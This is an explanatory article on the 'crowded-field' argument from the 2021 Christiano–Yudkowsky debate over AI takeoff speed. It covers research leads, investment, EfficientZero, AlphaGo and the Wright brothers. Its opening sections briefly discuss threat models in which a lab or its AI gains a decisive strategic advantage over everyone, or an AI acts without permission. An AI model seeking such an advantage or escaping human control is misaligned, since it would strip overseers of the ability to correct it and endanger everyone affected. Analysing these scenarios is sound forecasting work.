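# The crowded-field argument about AI progress

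## What the argument claims and where it came from

According to the crowded-field argument, once an area of artificial intelligence (AI) is worth a lot of money, many strong teams search it for improvements and together use up those that are both large and easy to make. After that, no single team should find a big advance that its rivals lack. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended this view in 2021 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expects AI to go from fairly harmless to uncontrollable with little in between. They were arguing about how suddenly very powerful AI would arrive, and much of their disagreement depended on whether one group could get there alone.

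### Takeoff, leads and why they matter

Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. People call a takeoff slow or fast depending on how long it lasts, though "slow" can be misleading. Tom Davidson built a model in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Scott Alexander, reviewing the model in *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023), admitted that he had called this kind of scenario a slow takeoff. He compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away.

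A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains models at or near the best capability of the day. Its lead is the time between when it reaches a capability and when the next lab does. In most industries, a lead of a few months brings some extra sales. A lead could matter more during takeoff, because a system that speeds up AI research might help its owner build the next one sooner. The worry is that one lab will make an unshared jump, a large gain in capability that no rival can match for a meaningful time. A big enough jump might give the lab (or its AI) a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of an edge to get its way against everyone else combined.

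The answer also affects what people should do now, as Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). In a gradual takeoff, everyone can see that something enormous is under way before the danger peaks. Researchers can test systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to get involved. But ordinary political and economic competition then decides the outcome, and nobody is in a position to steer it. A sudden takeoff gives little warning, so the methods for keeping AI safe must be ready beforehand, without trial and error. But whoever has the first such system controls the process and needn't lobby anybody. People who expect a gradual takeoff therefore have more reason to work on policy, while those who expect a sudden one have more reason to get the technical details right in advance.

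### From the 2018 essay to the 2021 conversations

The dispute began before Christiano joined it. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky about it. Hanson expected an AI revolution like the Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades and no single moment when it happened. Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years.

Christiano (2018) argued for gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog The Sideways View. The main argument is that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will have a slightly worse version of any incredibly powerful AI first, and that version would already be transforming the world. To distinguish slow takeoff from fast, Christiano proposed calling it slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before any one-year doubling begins. World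 output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling roughly every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, observed that the definition had caught on, but objected to using economic output for this purpose at all. Yudkowsky later made a similar complaint, arguing that regulation keeps most inventions out of the economy for years, so output could stay on its usual path until the day an AI acted without permission.

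Even if AI improves continuously, one lab could own the whole series of versions, each a little better than the last, with everyone else far behind. In the essay, Christiano answered this possibility with an economic argument. If a project can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that would merely transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. He also considered a "secret sauce", a single insight that turns a weak design into a hugely capable one. He thought such insights were uncommon in the history of technology and saw no reason for powerful AI to depend on one more than other inventions had.

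On September 14, 2021, at the request of another researcher, Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky wrote a long, exasperated commentary on each section of the essay in a chat channel. He thought the essay treated smooth progress as a default that needed no defence, then mostly explained away the exceptions. Christiano joined that evening, and they argued past midnight. Other researchers joined over the following two weeks. A second round, prompted by EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from unusually little play, ran from November 3 to 5. Both men added closing remarks late that month.

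Competition became central to the argument in these exchanges. Yudkowsky repeatedly cited AlphaGo, the Go program from the lab DeepMind, as a break in the trend. Christiano replied that such breaks happen when a large lab enters a field that a lone programmer had been leading, and that AI would not be such a field by the time it mattered. Anyone trying to pull ahead would then, he argued, be competing with an industry that had spent trillions of dollars on research.

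### The argument step by step

Christiano never laid the argument out as a proof, and his side of it is scattered over several days of chat messages. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. An area of AI that is worth a lot of money attracts effort, until many well-funded teams are trying to improve the same thing. It is then a crowded field.
2. That effort uses up the low-hanging fruit, meaning improvements that are large compared with the work needed to find them.
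3. The improvements that remain are small and laborious, and several teams are in a position to reach each of them.
4. So no lab gets an unshared jump.

The argument applies to takeoff only with the further premise that the line of research leading to world-changing AI itself takes place in a crowded field. Yudkowsky asked in November whether Christiano's view depended on this premise. Christiano replied that something like it was "definitely a load-bearing assumption".

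The argument's best-known phrase comes from an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano about technical tricks. Yudkowsky had suggested an AI system that doesn't work at all until someone tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a workable range during training. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but denied that it happens at the state of the art, because projects there "have picked the low hanging fruit" and giant wins no longer come easily. His claim is about how far the next discovery can improve on the world's best existing system, so it allows for teams that leap forward by learning what others already know.

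Christiano allowed for one other route to a giant win, in which a newcomer could improve faster than the incumbents and overtake them. A lot would then depend on whether the newcomer revealed its system while it was still slightly worse than the leader's or only once it was far better. He was betting that newcomers would appear early enough for rivals to react.

The four steps rest on two beliefs, which he set out on September 23. One is that useful things generally take a lot of work, which he called a strong empirical fact about technology. The other is that bigger returns generally draw more people, a somewhat weaker fact about sociology. He said that the two "combine disjunctively", meaning that either one alone would count against an unshared jump. Under the first, a team with a brilliant idea still has years of work ahead of it, and others may notice in that time. Under the second,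 many people will be looking for a valuable idea even if it takes little work. An unshared jump would therefore require an idea that takes little work and brings huge returns, in a place where hardly anyone looked.

Yudkowsky accepted that useful things often take a lot of work, but he thought this proved far too little. He argued that the work sometimes takes 20 people, or 200, and that core research teams often stop getting better beyond about 50. Christiano's conclusion also follows only if the decisive project costs something like $100 billion, several parties will have spent $10 billion first, and $10 billion buys a good part of the benefit. The objection is fair, because a project can be too much work for a lone genius and still be possible for one well-run team of 50.

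Christiano replied, in effect, that spending would grow. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and development and around $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions before takeoff. The speed of the increase also mattered to him. If spending went from $100 billion over the whole history of the field to $1 trillion in a single year, he said, his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's. A sudden increase in spending pays for searches that nobody has made before, so it can lead to large improvements even in a field that seems crowded because it has many researchers.

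### Three conclusions that people run together

People discussing the argument conflate three claims: that progress on some measure is smooth, that leads are short, and that several labs find the same idea independently. These are often true together, but none of them implies the others.

Chip manufacturing shows that progress can be smooth even when leads are not short. The industry improves steadily through many small innovations, its competitors invest billions, and it is about as close as real life comes to the world Christiano describes. Yet Yudkowsky pointed out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had an advantage in 2021 that no rival shared, and that Intel had held one before it. The best available chip can improve at a steady rate even if the same company always makes it.

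A lead can be short even when progress isn't smooth. In a case Yudkowsky put to Christiano, a company launches machine translation far better than anything on the market and sells it for a while, until others steal its ideas or Google buys it. Quality jumps and only one team makes the discovery, but its lead ends within a year or so.

Newton and Leibniz, for example, discovered calculus independently, roughly ten years apart. That gap would be very long in AI, and calculus was hardly a small step along an existing trend.

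The distinctions matter because each claim would support a different forecast. A leader gains little by keeping secrets if other labs catch up by finding things for themselves, but secrecy might extend its lead from weeks to years if they catch up by copying. Governments can use the smoothness of progress to estimate how much warning they will get, but not how many labs will be at the front. Steps 3 and 4 of the argument, which bear most directly on leads, require only that rivals could reach an improvement soon, not that they had already reached it.

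One of the few disagreements the two men put numbers on shows that evidence against the claim about pace can support the claim about leads. Commenting on the published September transcript, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 8%, having first said less than 4%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Progress had been faster than Christiano extrapolated, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better on pace, but only by a factor of about two, since neither man had thought the result likely. On leads, the same event seems to favor Christiano, because two labs reached the result in the same week.

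### How strongly Christiano held it

Christiano wrote in November that his beliefs about crowded fields were claims about what is "typically true", and that he was guessing powerful AI would be typical. A fourfold gain in one year on some benchmark therefore didn't contradict his view. He judged the likelihood of such a gain by how fast the field had been moving, how many people had worked on it, and how directly they had aimed at that benchmark. A jump becomes less likely as these factors increase, but never impossible.

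He also put the chance of fast takeoff at about 30% by his own measure, a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it, and the chance of the kind of world Yudkowsky imagines at 10 to 20%. The second figure is higher than a reader might expect, since he had called Yudkowsky's models of a sudden threshold "bonkers" during the September conversation. Asked whether he was being overconfident, he answered that he gave similar odds to several other strange futures, including one with no explosive growth, and that the probabilities had to fit together somehow.

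Christiano's 30% is not an estimate of the chance that the crowded-field argument fails, because output could double in a year without warning even if no lab finds something its rivals lack. For example, he thought a very sudden takeoff likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. Every lab might take part in that takeoff. He had at first said that he set the threshold to exceed any plausible historical precedent, but another commenter pointed out that one reconstruction of world output contains two episodes, from around the time of the agricultural revolution, in which growth sped up this sharply relative to its earlier pace. Christiano conceded the point, though he suspected that better data would make both accelerations look less sharp.

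When asked what would count against his view, he named big AI applications that come from clever insight in areas that aren't crowded. He wanted to quantify both "big" and "crowded". He said such a case would falsify his view if it were anywhere near the scale of world-changing AI, and even a single example a few orders of magnitude smaller would seriously challenge it. EfficientZero did not qualify because it had little economic value. He would have been really surprised if it had turned out to be crucial to making robots work, a problem that much larger and better-funded teams were already working on.

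He also had a financial version of the test. He would not be troubled much if an industry that spends $1 billion a year on a technology went from no profit to $1 billion a year of profit, but he would be if a project that had spent $1 billion then took in $100 billion a year. The test is reasonable, but it depends on how well crowding is measured. After a surprise, it is always tempting to say that the winning team had been working alone in a narrower field, and so not to count the case as an exception.

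### Yudkowsky's contrary picture

Yudkowsky borrowed a term from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses "secrets" for important things that people could find out but that few yet know. In Yudkowsky's reading, Christiano's future has no such secrets left. Everyone who matters knows the way to powerful AI and what each step would be worth, and several of them invest in every promising path as soon as it would be profitable. Yudkowsky granted that some industries are like this, with fierce competition and huge investments that add up to many tiny gains, but he denied that great moments in technology normally happen in such conditions. He wrote that big advances very often come from places where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap", and gave the Wright brothers and the first nuclear reactor as examples. A great deal of money was going into transport and weapons at the time, but very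 little of it went into airplanes or nuclear reactors.

So trillions of dollars could flow into AI and the decisive system could still be an odd prototype outside the mainstream. Somebody might put $1 billion into that approach before anyone else had put in $100 million. Historians would later point to the prototype's predecessors, but those need not have earned much or done much. In Yudkowsky's central model, general intelligence starts to work once enough pieces come together, as a nuclear pile runs away once each fission sets off slightly more than one further fission on average. His other recurring example was humans and chimpanzees, which have similar brains but vastly different effects on the world.

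These are separate objections. One is that the decisive work may happen outside the crowded field. The other, illustrated by the nuclear pile, is that a small improvement can have a large effect, even in the most crowded field. Yudkowsky did allow that the path to powerful AI might go through the middle of the gold rush, with dozens of competitors on it. He thought that sounded a little less like the history of technology he knew, and he expected everyone to die in that case too.

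He also described what the record should look like if he was right. Most weeks are uneventful even when progress is jerky, so Christiano would gain a little credit in nearly every ordinary week, and Yudkowsky would win back a larger amount once every year or two. Christiano agreed that no single result could settle much and that the fair test was many results taken together. He added that he would prefer that they both write down their predictions first.

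## When a field counts as crowded

The first step of the argument is that money draws a crowd of teams into a field. For the argument to work, the money has to arrive before the breakthrough, while the value of the area is still partly a guess. It is undisputed that money follows a breakthrough, but if it came only then, one team could make the breakthrough without competition, and the other teams would arrive after that team already had it.

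### Whether the money comes first

In the November exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano answered that people invest speculatively. He allowed that they can't always tell when an area is about to become very profitable, but he thought the signs were hard to miss entirely, and that higher stakes would lead people to invest on weaker signs. If an obscure method wasn't yet the best way to do anything useful, but needed only about four times too much data to do jobs people care about, he said a lot of people would already be extremely excited.

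Yudkowsky doubted that investors look so far ahead. In a September conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he compared AI with the stock market, where far more people can act on what they know, and can do so far more cheaply. Share prices were falling that week over Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property developer whose troubles Yudkowsky had been reading about for several weeks. He thought markets had also reacted late to Covid and the mortgage crisis. Christiano pointed out that the market had fallen only 1.5% from Friday to Tuesday, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the wider swings in prices more closely tied to Evergrande. Even on his account the delay was only a few weeks, and a lab wouldn't get very far with a field to itself for that long.

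Nvidia is a better test, although Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed it only briefly. It makes GPUs, the chips most labs use to train AI, and Christiano estimated in September 2021 that it sold them at a tenfold markup. Yudkowsky thought this was odd if Christiano's view of the world was right. In their published transcript, Christiano explained that Nvidia's lead had not been worth much until then because it had sold few GPUs outside gaming. He predicted that competitors would now erode the markup and that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC. He also admitted that he had been wrong to expect Google to compete harder.

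Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world, and over the next four years its shares rose far more than TSMC's. As Christiano expected, the money attracted effort from Google, Amazon and others, which spent heavily on their own chips. But that effort took much longer to threaten Nvidia than he expected.

### How much money, and how many searchers

In 2021, Christiano guessed that annual spending was $10 billion on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected spending to grow until the supply of skilled people limited it more than the supply of money did.

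He also ranked some areas from least to most competitive, starting with learning Atari games from very little play, followed by language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to world-changing AI to be far more competitive than any of these. Even language modelling in 2021, a year after GPT-3 came out, was not very competitive in his view, because it was three or four orders of magnitude smaller than semiconductors. If he was comparing research budgets, that puts it between $10 million and $100 million a year.

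Christiano's forecast therefore depended on when takeoff came, since an early takeoff would leave too little time for money to enter the field. Yudkowsky asked whether the forecast would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that if this meant AI rebuilding the solar system, and not just things feeling crazy, he would have been wrong, because some of his important assumptions would have failed.

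Investment has grown a great deal since then. In early 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were each on course to invest more than $100 billion in a year, and well over half a trillion dollars combined, mostly in data centres and the chips inside them. Christiano's prediction of rapidly rising investment was right, but comparing these figures with his from 2021 somewhat overstates the growth. His figures were for research, while most of the new money buys machines, and a data centre used only to answer customers' questions isn't doing research.

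Spending has grown many times over while the number of labs has perhaps doubled, so most of the extra money has gone into making each searcher bigger. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make the strongest models, and Meta and several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, are not far behind. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and DeepSeek in 2023, but mergers have also removed searchers. Google combined its two large AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023.

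Christiano said in November that companies can raise huge sums, hire huge numbers of people and systematically beat smaller coalitions. He guessed that a year of software progress was worth about as much as a doubling of hardware, so even a team with better ideas would need a lot of chips to compete. Yudkowsky replied that, under this model, no small software company should have beaten a big one between 1980 and 2000, but plenty did. He thought such upsets had since become rarer mainly because of regulation.

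Christiano's point about coalitions makes it less likely that a lone genius will overtake everyone. It also weakens the claim that rivals will be close behind, because a field with five giant labs has fewer independent chances of finding an idea than one with fifty medium-sized labs. The total budget alone is therefore a poor measure of crowding.

A count of the people working on a problem can overstate how many are looking for a new approach. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed machine translation, Yudkowsky guessed that perhaps 300 programmers in the world were working on it, but that most were applying existing techniques to another language or making small changes to beat the record by 1.2% and publish, and few were looking for a new approach. He suspected that GPT-3 already understood language well enough to translate very well, if somebody could work out how to use that knowledge.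 Christiano expected progress to look boring and probably to come from Google, and his recipe also began with training a big language model.

General-purpose language models have since caught up with dedicated translation systems in many languages. Yudkowsky was right that the main advance would not come from the specialists. But it came from a field that was getting more crowded every month, and Christiano had named the method.

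### EfficientZero

On November 3 Yudkowsky told Christiano about EfficientZero, which he thought might be a plain refutation. It had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, around two hours of play, and had done far better than any earlier program given so little data. Yudkowsky considered this kind of research the closest thing to a path to general AI, and DeepMind had worked on it.

EfficientZero combined two existing methods. MuZero, from DeepMind, learns its own model of how a game works and uses it to search ahead through possible moves. But DeepMind trained that model to predict only a few quantities, such as the reward and the best move, so it learned little from each frame. The previous record holder, an academic program called SPR, learned more from each frame by predicting its own internal description of what would come next, which contains hundreds of numbers, but it did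 not search ahead. EfficientZero predicts the next state in detail and searches ahead, and its developers added several other improvements.

Its average score relative to human players was 2.7 times the previous record, and its median score was 2.8 times. Yudkowsky thought these ratios gave almost no information about the size of the advance. He wanted to know how much more play an older program would have needed to do equally well. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that a version of MuZero that reuses past frames would have needed about four times as much. Christiano suspected the true figure was higher.

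He still didn't think EfficientZero counted against him. He roughly guessed that the best method had improved fourfold in one year and twofold the next, when MuZero came out. EfficientZero added another fourfold improvement, for a total of 32-fold over three years, so it was a good year's progress in a field that was already moving fast.

He also doubted that anyone had been trying very hard. MuZero had not held the record on this task even when it was published, and SPR came from a much smaller group. He thought that simply combining the two methods would have beaten the record by a good margin, and that academics hadn't done it because MuZero's search is hard to implement. He also thought a researcher in the area could have predicted the result. If DeepMind had made a comparable effort and failed, he would have given a new project of the same size only a 10 to 20% chance of making big progress.

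Nobody in the conversation knew how hard DeepMind had tried. Beth Barnes, another researcher, called EfficientZero's main idea "super obvious", remembered people discussing it around 2018, and couldn't see why DeepMind hadn't used it. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was speaking only for himself, speculated that the idea might hurt performance at board games. Richard Ngo saw a problem for Christiano either way. DeepMind believed that learning from less data was an important part of the path to general AI, so neglecting it would be evidence against a theory in which people work directly on whatever matters. Christiano replied that learning Atari in two hours was a peculiar goal, and that DeepMind had published only two blog posts about Atari in four years.

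His defence is plausible, but it depends on an estimate of effort that he made after seeing the result. If he had guessed differently about what DeepMind had been doing, the paper would have been a moderate surprise.

### The neglected corner

Yudkowsky replied that people could make Christiano's excuse about an AI advance that ends the world, too. If a fourfold jump is unremarkable because nobody had worked hard on the problem for two years, the approach that leads to powerful AI might be just as neglected beforehand. He wasn't surprised that civilization neglects research frontiers, and he saw no reason for that to change.

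Christiano conceded that his view needs the decisive research to be in the mainstream, but he used "mainstream" fairly loosely. He said the approach need not be the most profitable way to do anything and could still become prominent suddenly. It only had to be receiving far more investment than language models did in 2021. By the rough estimate above, language models received at most $100 million that year, and investors now put much more than that into unusual ideas in AI. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 with no product and a secret research plan, had raised $3 billion within a year. This fits Christiano's prediction that investors would speculate on obscure ideas, although in this case they were backing famous researchers as much as any particular idea.

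Yudkowsky also told a story to explain why investors might look in the wrong place. In the story, each species is a company, and Cheetahs Inc. makes money from running. Its owner can copy competitors. For almost all of history, the owner would study falcons, which are faster, and ignore humans, who are slow. Human intelligence helps with speed only once there is enough of it to build vehicles, and by then it is too late to start copying. Christiano objected that the story leaves out the earlier uses of intelligence. Humans were good at breeding animals long before they could build a car, so a sensible owner would have hired some. Similarly, he expected early general AI to be useful to robot designers well before it could replace them, and he expected that usefulness to attract money.

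### Where a field begins and ends

A commenter on one of the transcripts made the more basic objection that the argument's predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. Small start-ups sometimes beat large companies and make enormous profits. A defender of Christiano can say that each successful start-up was the only one working on its problem, so its field was not crowded. But the start-up was also part of the software industry, which was crowded. After a sudden takeoff, the same defender could say that AI was crowded but that "Technology X", which made the difference, was not. If defenders can redraw the boundary after the fact, no surprise can count against the theory.

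Another commenter replied that we should look at all start-ups together, not only the winners. If start-ups as a group returned 100% while the rest of the economy returned 5%, investors would be systematically overlooking something, which would count against Christiano's model. If start-ups returned 10% on average, including the failures, the winners were just risky bets that paid off.

This is a good test of whether money goes where the opportunities are, but it can't rule out a jump. Suppose investors put $1 million into each of 100 companies, 99 fail, and the last becomes worth $110 million. The average return is an ordinary 10%, but one company still has something nobody else has. The first commenter made much the same point, that expected progress can be smooth even when actual progress isn't.

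A third participant accepted that progress is jumpier in narrow fields than in broad ones and argued that the relevant scale for takeoff is the whole world economy. Start-ups can reach a value of $1 billion within a few years, but as of 2021 none had reached $1 trillion in under a decade. That pattern looks less secure now. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) describes the stock-market debut of Anthropic, a five-year-old company, as the biggest in history. The first commenter objected that averaging over a broad field can hide the development that matters. For example, the Manhattan Project might look like a modest step in an index of all military technology.

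Christiano's own reply was the most useful, because he defined the field by its goal. He argued that if a goal is obviously valuable, many people will try every approach they can think of, and he would be surprised if a neglected technique suddenly overtook the best existing one. He was willing to apply this even to a goal as broad as making money. He thought such upsets did happen but accounted for a minority of progress. He argued that a new technique usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in a big field people notice it and invest heavily before it catches up. The main exception he saw was a private project that works quietly for perhaps 20 person-years before announcing anything.

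A test of the argument would have to fix the field's boundary before the result is known. Forecasters could choose a task that people pay for, such as translating a page, and count everyone working on it by any method. They would record the total spending, how it divides among methods, the number of separate teams and the recent rate of improvement. They would also agree on what counts as a jump, such as three years' worth of progress in one year. On Christiano's account, the winning method should already have a sizeable share of the spending a year or so before it wins. If it had only 1% and won by a wide margin, that would count against the theory, and nobody could defend the theory by calling that 1% a separate field.

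### The Wright brothers

Thiel calls something undiscovered but discoverable a secret, and Yudkowsky's favorite example was the airplane. Thiel argues that people have to believe secrets exist before they will look for them, and that innovation slowed in rich countries because people stopped believing this. The Wright brothers believed it. They concentrated on stability and built a wind tunnel, and their machine flew in December 1903. Yudkowsky noted that their earlier prototypes were not working airplanes that flew 80% slower.

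Christiano agreed that the Wright brothers knew something others didn't, but pointed out that the first airplane had to become much better before it was important. He thought this was "intimately related" to why so few people were working on airplanes.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who often explained Christiano's position in these debates, did so in the next part of her discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky. She said that Christiano expects smooth progress on measures that many people care about and are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. He does not expect it on measures such as height flown, which hardly anyone was working on. The first flight did not change the cost of travel. On this view AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight, which Cotra suggested was AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. She compared the years since then to the decades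 in which aircraft gradually became useful.

Yudkowsky rejected this way of thinking altogether. He said the airplane was just something that happened one day, and that anyone can fit it into a grand story about travel afterwards. He doubted that people who reasoned this way at the time would have predicted it.

The history partly supports both of them. The field was small but not empty. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, built a flying machine with $50,000 from the US War Department. It crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. The brothers had spent about $1,000. So some money came before the breakthrough, but most of it went to a team that failed. The Wrights' jump also went unshared for years. When Wilbur Wright demonstrated the airplane in France in 1908, no European could control an aircraft nearly as well.

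But the Wright brothers could do very little with their invention at first. The US Army didn't take delivery of an airplane until 1909, and the first scheduled passenger service began in 1914, when there were already many manufacturers. The brothers did have a real secret, but it lasted so long partly because it wasn't yet worth much. People still disagree about whether the first version of a new kind of AI would be similarly feeble. If it were useful at once, rivals might not have years to catch up, as the Wrights' rivals did.

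Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about the value of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky cited it as a leap that stunned the specialists, made by the one lab that knew how to combine so many techniques. Christiano said he had no idea what it was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was "pretty small". Its creators shared a Nobel Prize four years later, which shows that it mattered to science but not how crowded the field had been.

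### "Someone would have already found it"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, returned to the question in 2025. He doesn't expect large language models ever to become superhuman AI. He thinks somebody will eventually discover a different learning algorithm, more like the human brain's, that needs so little computing power that a single gaming chip could train it. The natural objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful approach if it existed, and Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano.

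Byrnes conceded that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. But he listed a few late inventions, including wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose thickest part is closer to the hands, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase and the bat are good evidence that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because luggage companies have never employed thousands of researchers to look for ideas.

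Byrnes's better argument is about why money might not arrive in time. He argues that a new approach will struggle to get attention or make money until it can do something that language models can't, and language models can already do a lot. The crowd working on one method therefore makes neighbouring methods look worthless. He also thinks that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the new approach's first impressive results from superhuman AI, so investors who waited for those results would be too late.

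One critic replied that the new algorithm would first appear in a worse form, which people would combine with language models and run in enormous data centres. The critic argued that this would produce a system that could do much of the work of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman one on a gaming chip. Byrnes was skeptical that the useful part of the algorithm could be added to a language model. They disagree about how the algorithm works, so the history of investment can't settle the question.

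Byrnes also compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody had solved it, despite a $1 million prize and the prospect of lasting fame. He suggested that this was simply because it was hard, and that the proof might still turn out to be short and elegant.

The comparison is now out of date. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, had found a proof that runs to 17 million lines of computer-checked code. According to Romero, Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages. A short proof may still exist, but the first one found was very long and came from one of the best-funded labs in the world, which is closer to how Christiano expects hard problems to be solved.

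Byrnes's strongest evidence is the human cortex, which runs a learning algorithm that lets people found companies and invent sciences. Nobody knows how that algorithm works. This is good evidence that an important idea remains undiscovered, but it is much less clear that one small team will find it alone, since by his own account people have already spent decades and billions of dollars looking.

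## Whether searching uses up the large improvements

A crowd of teams matters to Christiano's argument because their searching uses up the large, easy improvements. Researchers can't test everything, so they start with the ideas that seem to offer the most improvement for the least work. They test a change that might halve the cost of training and would take a week before one that might save 5% and would take six months. Once they have tried the most promising ideas, each further week of work tends to yield less. Christiano told Yudkowsky he expected things that people haven't spent much money on to be easier to improve than things they have spent a lot on.

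One public contest has followed this pattern. Since May 2024, programmers have competed to train a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to a fixed standard in the least time. A commenter on Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) analysed the records and found that the trend changed around the twelfth. The fitted slopes imply that each doubling of the number of records cut the training time by about 43% before that point and about 31% after it.

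The contest fixes the model and the data, so its participants probably run out of ideas faster than a lab would. Christiano allowed for "new fruit that becomes more important as you scale". Bigger models and new chips bring new problems, and solving them can take a lot of work for little visible gain. According to figures collected by another commenter, large training runs since 2019 have used about 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical speed, with no steady rise. Engineers have kept finding improvements, but the move to ever larger clusters has offset most of them.

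### Research as a market

Economists make a similar argument about shares. If a share were obviously worth more than its price, somebody would already have bought it, so an efficient market leaves no easy profits. Christiano applies a similar financial test to research. He would be surprised by a return far larger than the money spent, but not by a tenfold return "in a given case that was selected for working well".

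The allowance is reasonable because, as with start-ups, one can't infer much about the average return from a few winners. But the same reasoning would also allow for a hundredfold return if enough other teams had failed. Applying the test requires knowing how many projects failed, and labs rarely publish their failures.

An efficient market can still be volatile. Yudkowsky suggested that if Christiano expected smooth progress, he should be willing to sell cheap insurance against sudden breaks in today's trends. Cotra replied that Christiano had more faith in markets than Yudkowsky did, so he had no reason to charge less than the market price. Yudkowsky answered that the future should then behave like the market, where insurance against wild swings isn't cheap. He had a point, because share prices jump when there is news, and efficiency means only that investors couldn't have predicted which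 way. Likewise, a crowd of researchers can use up the improvements that people can recognise beforehand, but not those that look ordinary until somebody tests them.

Research is also less efficient than a stock market. An investor who spots an underpriced share can buy it without knowing how to run the company, and the purchase raises a price that everyone can see. A researcher who thinks the field is neglecting a method has to build it, usually on an employer's expensive computers, and rivals learn nothing from the experiment if the employer keeps it secret.

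Researchers also follow fashion. In 2020 a team at OpenAI published a rule for dividing training compute between a bigger model and more text, but the rule put too much into the model. DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with Chinchilla, a model that was smaller than its rivals but learned from far more text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at 2023's scale, a lab following the old rule would have needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same result.

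Byrnes explains the delay more charitably. The mistake cost little until training runs became huge, and checking the rule meant paying for many large runs, so on this account people found the improvement soon after it became worth finding. Even so, a large saving that required no new invention was available for up to two years in a field that several rich labs were already searching.

### AlphaGo

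In a 2013 survey of progress in chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical problem, the researcher Katja Grace found mostly incremental improvements that formed fairly smooth curves over periods of years (cited in Hernandez and Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, 2020). Go programs had been improving by about one "stone", the unit of handicap, each year. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

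Christiano attributed the jump to a large lab entering a field where one of the strongest programs, Zen, was mostly the work of a single programmer. In a simple model, a program improves by a fixed amount each time the total effort spent on the problem doubles. If a field has had 20 person-years of work, a lab that adds 20 more in one year produces a doubling that might otherwise have taken decades. If the field has had 2,000 person-years, the same lab adds only 1% to the total, and the improvement is barely noticeable.

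Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how big the jump was, and Christiano's estimate kept rising. He first measured it in stones. In 2012 the best programs played at the level of a strong amateur. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was only 4 or 5 stones better, which was roughly on trend, and one of those stones came from running on more hardware. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that learned without studying human games, was about 8 stones better than that version, which he thought put it five or six years ahead of schedule.

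He then repeated the calculation in Elo points, the rating scale that chess players use. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At that rate, the gain would have taken 16 years rather than five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware and some more for a rating method that exaggerates differences at the top. His final guess was about ten years, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

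Yudkowsky worried that somebody had looked back and chosen stones as the measure because they made the past seem predictable. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from before AlphaGo. He also thought AlphaGo had been easy to predict after a 2014 paper on using neural networks to choose moves. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had said so at the time.

Yudkowsky was also wrong about what people had expected. He recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee. A commenter found that the forecasts just before the match were 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus, both forecasting sites, and that neither figure had moved much since early February.

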